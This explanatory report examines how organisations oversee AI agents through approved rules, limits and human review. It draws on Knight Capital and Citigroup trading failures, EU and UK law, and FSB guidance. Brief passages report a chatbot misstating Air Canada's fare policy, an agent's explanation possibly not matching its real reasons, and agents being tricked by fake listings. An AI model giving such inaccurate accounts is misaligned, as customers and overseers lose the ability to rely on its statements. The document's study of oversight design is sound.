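Courts and agencies correct their rules partly by explaining their decisions in public. US agencies generally publish a proposed rule and accept comments before adopting it, and a person who loses a case can read the court's reasons and appeal. A retailer's customers may not know about the $50 limit. If they did, they could point out an unfair condition, but dishonest customers would also learn how much they could claim without a clerk's review. A company could publish the conditions customers need to understand and keep its fraud thresholds private.

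An appeal also needs reliable reasons. A clerk who refused a refund can explain why and answer questions, although people don't always know why they made a decision. An AI agent's explanation may not match what led to its action, so the retailer should keep the customer's message, the order record and the version of the rule that applied. A person can then decide the case again without relying on the agent's explanation.

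The political safeguard from the Denver valuation case is also weaker for a company's customers. The Court accepted a rule without individual hearings partly because property owners had power over the officials who made it. A customer can't vote out a retailer's managers, and may have no practical alternative if the company is a bank or the only local electricity supplier. The less power customers have to change a rule or leave, the more they need a person who can hear why the rule shouldn't apply to them.

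## How financial markets limit automated trading in advance

Trading software can send more than 1,000 orders a second, far too many for a person to approve one at a time. Brokers therefore set limits in advance, and software checks each order against them. Both the United States and the European Union require this form of rule approval by law. Two expensive errors, at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, show how such limits fail.

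### The US rule on market access

Only brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so customers such as hedge funds trade through a broker. By 2010 some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without any checks on the way. Traders called this "naked" access. Some brokers relied on a customer's assurance that it had its own checks.

In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, calculated how many orders a faulty algorithm could place. At 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes. A person who spent one second on each order would need more than 33 hours to approve them.

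The SEC responded with Rule 15c3-5, which put an end to naked access. Brokers must have automatic controls that are "reasonably designed" to stop an order before it reaches the exchange if:

- it would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over a credit or capital threshold;
- its price or size suggests a mistake, or it appears to duplicate another order;
- the customer or broker may not trade that security.

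The capital threshold applies to a total, like a limit on all the refunds for one purchase. The check for mistakes has to cover orders placed over a short period as well as single orders, so a burst of small orders can trigger it.

The SEC lets each broker set its own thresholds, because a broker that serves small investors has different risks from one that serves high-speed traders. But the broker must keep the checks under its direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception for customers that are brokers themselves. Several firms argued that exchanges were better placed to run some of the checks. The SEC agreed that exchanges' tools could help, but left the responsibility with brokers.

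A broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The chief executive is therefore accountable for the limits, although nobody has to approve individual orders.

*Market Access Rule*, part of the 2026 report by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, lists failings that are still common among brokers. Some firms set thresholds that make no sense for their business. Others lack procedures for approving changes to thresholds during the day, or for making sure that temporary increases end.

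### The EU's rules and the power to cancel every order

The EU's equivalent rules are in MiFID II, a financial markets law that has applied since 2018. These rules cover trading in which a computer decides details such as an order's timing, price or quantity with little or no human involvement. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which enforces similar rules, summarised the EU requirements in its *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup.

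| Stage | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU rules under MiFID II |
|---|---|---|
| Before new software runs | General duty to manage risk | Full testing, and authorisation by someone whom senior management has designated |
| Before each order | Limits on credit, capital, price and size; checks for duplicates | Limits on price, value, volume, number of messages, and market and credit risk |
| During trading | Immediate reports of completed trades to surveillance staff | Real-time monitoring; power to cancel all unexecuted orders at once |
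| Every year | Review, and certification by the chief executive | Self-assessment and a validation report |

The two sets of rules use the same basic method, but the EU's are more explicit about testing and stopping automated trading. Under the EU rules, a firm must have "kill functionality", which withdraws every order still waiting at an exchange. The firm's compliance staff must also be in contact with the people who can use this function.

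Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades. If a retailer had the same power over its refund agent, it could withdraw queued payments but not those customers had already received. Somebody also has to realise in time that the firm needs to stop trading, which Knight Capital struggled to do.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, about a year after the US rule began to apply, its software traded out of control for 45 minutes and the firm lost more than $460 million. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*.

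Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing new code. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The missed server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so when orders arrived with that setting, seven servers ran the new code and the eighth ran Power Peg.

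Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. Without the counter, the server kept trading after the customer's order was complete. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell.

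Before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails, starting at about 8:01, that referred to the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Once trading began, senior staff could see a large position building up but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers started running Power Peg too.

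The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any software that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, so whoever was watching had to know the figure. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop near $2 million would have ended the episode almost immediately.

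Knight did have automatic checks on customers' orders, but most of them ran before the orders reached the router, where the fault was. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The router sent out millions of orders for the 212 it had received, a mismatch that can be detected without judging whether a particular trade is sensible. A retailer could run a similar check by comparing the number of refunds its agent pays with the number that customers request.

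The annual certification didn't help either. Knight's chief executive had signed it in March 2012, after eight senior employees signed statements of their own, and all of them believed the firm complied. By mistake, the certificate said only that Knight had "processes" for complying, which the SEC found inadequate. But correct wording would not have stopped the orders. In its initial review, Knight had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

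Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in an earlier error in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices. The firm corrected that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The software treated this as 58 million units of a share index, each worth about $7,684, and created 349 orders worth $444 billion in total.

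The trader did check the size of the basket. But a data feed had failed, so the software multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of by the index price. The field the trader checked therefore showed −58 million. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

The basket then passed through several controls, which the FCA describes in detail (the values are rounded):

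| Control | What happened | Value that could still trade |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on each stock | Blocked 58 orders | $196 billion |
| A box with 711 warnings | The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden | $196 billion |
| A final confirmation box | The trader clicked "OK" | $196 billion |
| Checks on entry to the trading algorithm | Blocked 7 orders because of missing data or closed markets | $189 billion |
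| Automatic checks during trading | Suspended 242 orders | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm was spreading its sales over the day. At 9:07 a.m. the trader looked at a separate risk screen, saw a position that made no sense and found the mistake. Cancelling the orders took several attempts and succeeded at 9:10, about 14 minutes after trading began. By then the software had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of large financial firms, later fined it a total of £61.6 million.

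Two teams were supposed to monitor the trading, but neither stopped it. The team that usually watched the desk's orders was on leave, and its replacement didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders. The other team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

### A fixed limit and a prompt in the same event

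The fixed limits stopped about 56% of the basket's value before it reached the trading algorithm. The prompts stopped none of it.

The prompts were badly designed. Only 18 of the 711 warnings were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss the rest unread. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 warnings concerned fixed limits that the trader couldn't override, but they were listed with hundreds of warnings that the trader could override. The warning about the total value of the basket was at the bottom, and because of the failed data feed, it showed only that the total was unavailable. The final confirmation did show the total, about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, but the trader still clicked "OK".

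The fixed limits also had a serious gap, because they applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. The 291 orders that got through averaged about $670 million, so each could pass even though the total was far too large. In the same way, an agent with a $50 limit on each refund can pay four refunds of $45. Citigroup's New York desk had used a fixed limit on the whole basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error. That limit would have stopped the entire basket, but the London desk didn't have one.

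A $4 billion limit would still have allowed the trader to sell almost 70 times the intended amount. Citigroup could set it lower, but would then block some large orders that its traders meant to place. Prompts are useful for orders between the usual size and the fixed limit, where software can't tell a mistake from an unusual but valid order. The FCA says that well-designed pop-ups give traders a chance to pause and review an order. A one-line prompt comparing the basket's value with the desk's usual orders would have given this trader a better chance of noticing the error. A single failure also doesn't show how often prompts work.

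Citigroup's limits had also become less effective. One control suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff raised the trigger from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the error more than two years later. At 15%, the control suspended only 8 of the orders.

The PRA found that traders elsewhere in the firm changed a limit on the size of electronic price quotes about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed. Only 31 of the changes were increases, but a limit offers little more protection than a prompt if the people it restrains can change it on their own. Citigroup's internal auditors had also warned in 2020 that managers in part of the business weren't monitoring how traders overrode warnings.

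Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup added a $4 billion limit on baskets in London, cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price trigger to 5%.

### What carries over to AI agents

High-speed trading is too fast for people to approve each order, so trading firms can only decide which rules to use. Most organisations that use AI agents could have people approve each action instead. A retailer with 1,000 refunds a day, for example, could pay clerks to approve them all, so it has to decide whether rules are better.

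If the retailer does choose rules, it can copy much of what brokers do. A daily limit on refunds should stop payments when the agent reaches it. A limit that only turns the total red on a manager's screen is no better than Knight's. The last check should come immediately before the money leaves, so it also catches faults in the software that handles approved refunds. If managers raise the limit for the busy weeks after Christmas, the software should lower it again on a set date. The retailer should control these checks itself instead of relying on assurances from the company that supplies the agent.

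It also needs written instructions on when to switch the agent off. Knight's technicians had no such instructions for their router, so they tried to repair it while it was still trading.

Limits are much harder to set for actions that don't involve money. Every share order has a price and a quantity, so software can add up the value of thousands of orders for different companies and compare each order's price with the current market price. Refunds have amounts too, but the harm from an email, a deleted file or a changed customer record has no common unit. A limit of 50 emails a day would allow 50 emails about delivery dates, which may do no harm, but it would also allow a single email that gives a customer's address to a stalker, which could be disastrous.

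The retailer can still limit what software can count, such as the number of people who receive a message, the customer records an agent reads in an hour or the files it deletes during a task. These limits are good at catching repetition, which was Knight's problem. They restrict how far a mistake can spread but not how bad a single action can be. They also have to cover every route the agent could use. A broker can send all its orders through one set of checks, but an agent might contact the same customer by email, text message or web chat, each of which runs on separate software.

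Some of the brokers' controls don't depend on measuring anything. Brokers have to block trades in securities that a customer isn't allowed to trade, and keep unauthorised people out of their systems. An agent can have similar restrictions, such as a list of approved email recipients or a folder it can never open. These prevent some of the worst actions without anyone having to quantify the harm, but they don't stop the agent from sending an approved recipient something it shouldn't.

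Trading firms can also close a mistaken position by making the opposite trades, because other people will buy or sell the shares at some price. Knight lost more than $460 million on its unwanted positions, but it could calculate that loss. The retailer has no similar way to undo the mistake when its agent sends an address to the wrong person.

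## What the law asks of human oversight of AI, and who answers for harm

Few laws require a person to approve every decision an AI system makes. Most let people approve rules in advance, as long as somebody can step in and anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for a human to review it. But a clerk who signs whatever the software suggests may not legally count as having made the decision.

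How much human involvement an organisation needs depends mainly on what is at stake for the person affected. Most AI laws barely apply to the retailer's refund agent. But suppose the retailer also lends customers money to buy washing machines, and a second agent decides who gets a loan. A refusal can matter a great deal to a customer, and European law sets conditions on how the retailer makes that decision.

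### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its main oversight duties only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. These duties would therefore cover the lending agent but not the refund agent.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The amount of oversight should match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

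- understand the system's limits and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output in a particular case;
- stop it safely.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each loan. The retailer's managers could approve a lending rule and let the agent apply it, as long as staff could reverse any decision and halt the agent. The retailer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It would also need to monitor or audit the loans that no clerk sees.

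Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only when a system identifies somebody remotely, for example by matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although a false match can be especially harmful in these areas.

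A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4%. If both simply trust the system's match score, the figure could stay close to 20%.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the lending agent, and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside products. These dates appear in a working paper submitted with GOLDAi's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a software company's response to a consultation on AI in finance.

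In the opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody explains how to provide this oversight or enforce it. The complaint about enforcement is too strong, because the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a large company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't specify how many cases one person can oversee or how long a review should take, so companies will have to work that out themselves.

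### Decisions that are automated in substance

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to requiring a human decision. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing a loan normally has such an effect, but refusing a $32 refund probably doesn't.

An organisation can still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

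Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the outcome. A person who routinely applies the software's result without influencing it doesn't count.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay a debt and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused one applicant a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer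 loan.

The Court wanted to close a gap in people's protection. If only the lender counted as making the decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation. But the lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could reply that it hadn't decided anything.

The judgment means the retailer can't rely on a clerk's signature. If its agent scores applicants and a clerk refuses everyone with a low score, the decision may be automated in substance. Frequent agreement between clerk and agent doesn't prove this, because the agent may usually be right. The retailer would have a stronger case if its clerks saw evidence beyond the score, had time to examine it and could show why they sometimes disagreed.

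A lender could also let the agent grant loans under an approved rule and send every likely refusal to a person who makes a fresh decision. AWS's food-assistance example divides cases similarly. The loan approvals would still be automated decisions and need a legal basis, but few customers would want to contest them.

Refused customers may also be entitled to an explanation. A phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. A written rule makes such an account easier to give, since the retailer can tell a customer which condition they failed to meet.

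### The UK's 2025 reform

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 widened the legal grounds on which organisations can make significant decisions automatically. They can now rely on most of the ordinary grounds for using personal data, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

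In return, the organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), an article by the law firm Freshfields, notes that these rights may apply when an AI agent makes a payment without meaningful human review.

The retailer could therefore use the same lending rule in Berlin and Birmingham, but in Berlin it would need one of the three GDPR exceptions. In Birmingham an approved rule is usually enough if refused customers can get a person to review their case. The UK approach relies more on that later review because the law restricts the first decision less.

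### Financial authorities and Singapore on agents

Financial authorities increasingly doubt that people can approve everything an agent does. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that relying on a human in the loop every time an agent acts is "unlikely to be realistic", according to Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*. She suggested that firms may need more sophisticated ways to govern agents and assign accountability. Nikhil Rathi, head of the UK's FCA, said that accountability must remain clear and that firms must design agents with the right human oversight.

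In a later review, the FCA's Sheldon Mills predicted that agents would change how financial firms sell products, handle complaints and manage risk, and recommended an "agentic supervisory model" for the FCA. Pinsent Masons expects the findings to prompt a review of which activities the FCA regulates.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. In June, the FSB (2026) proposed 12 practices for financial firms that use AI, and described them as a toolkit, not an international standard. Its draft report defines human-in-the-loop oversight as a person approving every decision the AI makes, and suggests it when accuracy matters more than speed, such as when approving a health insurance claim.

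For agents and other highly autonomous systems, the draft describes "human-in-command" oversight, in which people decide how much autonomy to allow and set the guardrails. This is the managers' part of rule approval. The clerks' part resembles what the FSB calls "human-on-the-loop" oversight, which it defines to include people who step in only when needed, for example when the AI's reported confidence is low.

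Under the draft, firms might supplement rules with human approval for high-risk actions or for steps outside an agent's original scope. For payments above a certain value, they might require approval from one or even two people, or keep agents from accessing the payment system directly. The draft also advises firms to investigate reviewers who approve every recommendation, and to assign monitoring to staff who didn't design the system. A firm remains accountable even if machines do most of the monitoring.

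The reason for this mixture, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, is that watching agents' decisions in real time becomes impractical as their use grows. The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the guidance now calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval. Because these triggers are rules, the final version makes the rules stricter without requiring approval of every action.

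The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees". Agents don't reason like people, and PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning that their capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. The retailer should therefore reconsider an agent's limits whenever it gives the agent a new tool, even though an employee's authority can stay the same for years.

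US banking regulators have been less specific. In April 2026 they revised their guidance on managing model risk but excluded generative and agentic AI, according to the working paper from GOLDAi. Banks must use their broader risk controls for agents, and the regulators plan to ask for comments on whether they should do more.

The Singapore government's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary and covers all industries. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can do and which systems it can reach. It also advises them to choose checkpoints where the agent needs a person's approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to test whether the people giving approval remain effective. Under this approach, people approve the rules for ordinary actions and approve the most dangerous actions individually.

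### When a customer approves a budget

A customer who lets a shopping agent spend up to £100 a month gives it standing authority, which is permission granted once for purchases the customer hasn't seen. The agent could buy shoes for £60 and a lamp for £30 within that limit, but adding a £25 book would take the month's total to £115 and exceed it.

UK law isn't clear even about the purchases within the budget. Payment firms generally bear the loss from unauthorised payments, but the customer never specifically authorised the shoes or the lamp. Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators could ask first whether the customer gave the agent authority at all, and then whether each purchase stayed within it. The company that deployed the agent might have to bear some responsibility for the book. It is currently unclear whether the customer, the developer, the payment firm or the merchant would bear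 the loss.

UK and EU rules also require payment firms to check customers' identity using two of three things: something they know, something they have or a physical trait such as a fingerprint. An agent can't provide a physical trait, but Freshfields describes a solution in which the customer passes the check once and the agent receives a digital token, limited in time and scope, to present with later purchases. Another option is a prepaid wallet. If it holds £100 and can't be overdrawn, the agent can't spend £115, whatever its instructions are.

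A wallet doesn't stop a fraudster from tricking an AI agent with a fake product listing. Under UK rules on bank-transfer scams, the firm that sends the money must in most cases reimburse the customer, up to £85,000, and splits the cost equally with the firm that received it. Freshfields suggests that regulators might take a similar approach to agents.

US law is clearer about disputes between customers and banks, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's summary. A consumer who gives an agent their payment credentials generally answers for what it does with them, unless they have told the bank that they withdrew its authority or the bank broke its own security procedures. Credit cards give consumers an extra way to dispute a purchase:

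| What the agent did | Payment from a bank account | Payment by credit card |
|---|---|---|
| Bought something within the limits that the customer dislikes | The customer bears the loss | The same, unless the customer didn't accept the goods or the seller didn't deliver them as agreed; then the merchant usually bears it |
| Exceeded the customer's limits | The law presumes the customer authorised it | Arguably authorised, if the agent appeared to have authority; the customer can dispute the goods as above |
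| Paid after the customer told the bank to stop accepting the agent | The bank may bear the loss | The card issuer may bear the loss |

A business and its bank can agree in advance on a security procedure for payments. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment generally binds the business even if nobody authorised it. A business that lets an agent pay suppliers needs its own limits on those payments, because the bank may not have to refund an unauthorised one.

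US law is much less clear about disputes between a customer and the company that provides the agent. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that matches every preference the customer selected but leaves one hour between connecting flights to clear customs and recheck bags. The customer can argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, and the provider can reply that the agent followed its instructions. A court would look at what the customer said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

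Goodwin advises providers to record the types of purchase, amounts, merchants and times that the customer allowed, and to pause for confirmation when a purchase is unusual. If a customer narrows or withdraws the agent's authority, the change should take effect before the next payment. Visa already requires providers of agentic payments to register with it, verify the customer's instruction and enforce matching controls. Records of what the customer allowed help decide who is right, but they won't include a limit on connection times if the customer never thought to set one.

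### Who takes the blame

A law that requires a human reviewer can create a false sense of safety. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that an algorithm does something badly and add a person to compensate, without checking how well the two work together. This can fail, as it did in the trial with heart-sound recordings, where participants working with a failing AI did worse than people working alone.

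Crootof and colleagues don't argue for or against automation. They want lawmakers to decide what the person is for and then regulate the whole system, as they do with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They list nine possible roles for the person. Rule approval suits some of these much better than others:

| What the person is there to do | Can people do this by approving rules? |
|---|---|
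| Correct mistakes | Only in cases that the rule escalates or an audit picks |
| Stop the system in an emergency | Yes, if somebody also monitors it and can halt it |
| Justify decisions | Partly, by explaining the rule |
| Slow the process down | Only at escalations |
| Take responsibility | Yes, if the rule has an owner with real authority |
| Protect the dignity of the person affected | Not without a way to reach a human |

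In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. The policies can then legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

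His standard is demanding but fair, and it should apply to rules too. The retailer should test whether its clerks catch wrong refusals before it presents them as a safeguard, and it should test its lending rule on past applications before it presents the rule as one.

Reviewers can also end up with the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, which was in fact stuck open. Early accounts blamed the operators, although the control room had misled them.

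A clerk who approves a fraudulent refund late in the day could be in the same position. The record shows the clerk's name and the time of approval, but not that the screen didn't show the previous day's payment or that managers expected 60 approvals an hour. Per-action approval makes it easy to identify the last person who handled a decision, but that person may not be the one most able to prevent the mistake.

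Rule approval moves responsibility towards the managers who approved the rule, the engineers who coded it and whoever maintains it. They usually have more power than the clerk to prevent the next mistake. GOLDAi takes this view in its response to the FSB, arguing that people should answer for the design of rules, their translation into code and the handling of escalated cases. Its founder, Malka Sprung, proposes a design in which an AI model may suggest an action, but a separate system of approved rules must authorise it and record the facts and the version of the rule. Sprung discloses a commercial interest and a pending patent, and her paper doesn't compare the design's results with those of other approaches.

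GOLDAi singles out an example from the FSB's draft report in which a bank's agent proposes new fraud-detection rules and the bank's fraud team approves each one before it takes effect. If a rule later blocks honest customers, the bank can identify who approved it. But the team may have been unable to foresee the problem, and the agent's developer, the engineers and the managers can each blame the others.

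UK financial regulation already makes senior managers responsible for the areas they run, even when those areas use AI that their firm didn't build. They don't yet know exactly how much checking that requires. Freshfields reports that a parliamentary committee has asked the FCA for practical guidance on what senior managers must do to prevent harm from AI.

A company may still have to compensate a customer, however it divides responsibility among its staff. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip, which contradicted the airline's policy. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning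 would apply equally to a retailer's refund agent.

Developers may also have to pay compensation under a new EU directive, which extends strict product liability to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. The directive covers injury, damage to property and lost personal data, but not the purely financial loss from a refused refund or loan.

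### A person who will look at the case again

Better accountability for rules doesn't help a customer who wants a person to consider their case. Suppose the lending rule excludes anyone who has been in their job for less than six months. A nurse who changed hospitals last month, with no break in her income, would be refused a loan. The managers can defend the rule as a whole, but none of them has considered her case.

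The usual reply is to let her appeal to a person who can make an exception to the rule, as UK law requires for significant automated decisions. If the reviewer can only confirm that she started the job last month, they are applying the same rule again. The reviewer needs to see her earlier payslips and have the authority to grant the loan.

Reviewing refusals only on request takes far less work than reviewing all of them, but it misses wrong refusals that nobody appeals. Suppose the lending agent refuses 200 people a day and 20 of them ask for a review. At 15 minutes each, those reviews take five hours, compared with 50 hours for all 200. If 10 of the 200 refusals are wrong and only three of those customers appeal, even a perfect reviewer would leave the other seven without a loan they should have had. People may not appeal because they don't know they can, don't understand the reason for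 the refusal, or need the washing machine that week and can't wait for a review.

The retailer can reach more of them by giving the reason for each refusal and a simple way to reply. It can also audit some of the 180 refusals that nobody challenged. A random 20 would include at least one of the seven wrong refusals on slightly more than half of days. The retailer could still offer those customers a loan.

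Appeals can also improve the rule if the reviewer talks to the people who maintain it. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that good oversight depends on relationships among the staff who use an AI system, its developers and the people it affects, as well as on one person's interaction with the software. After several nurses appeal, the managers could change the condition to six months of continuous work in the same occupation. If reviewers correct each case without telling anyone, the next nurse will have to appeal too.

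An appeal works only if the retailer can still put things right. It can grant the nurse her loan a few days late, but it can't take back a customer's address that its agent has sent to a stalker. A person has to review cases like that before the agent acts.
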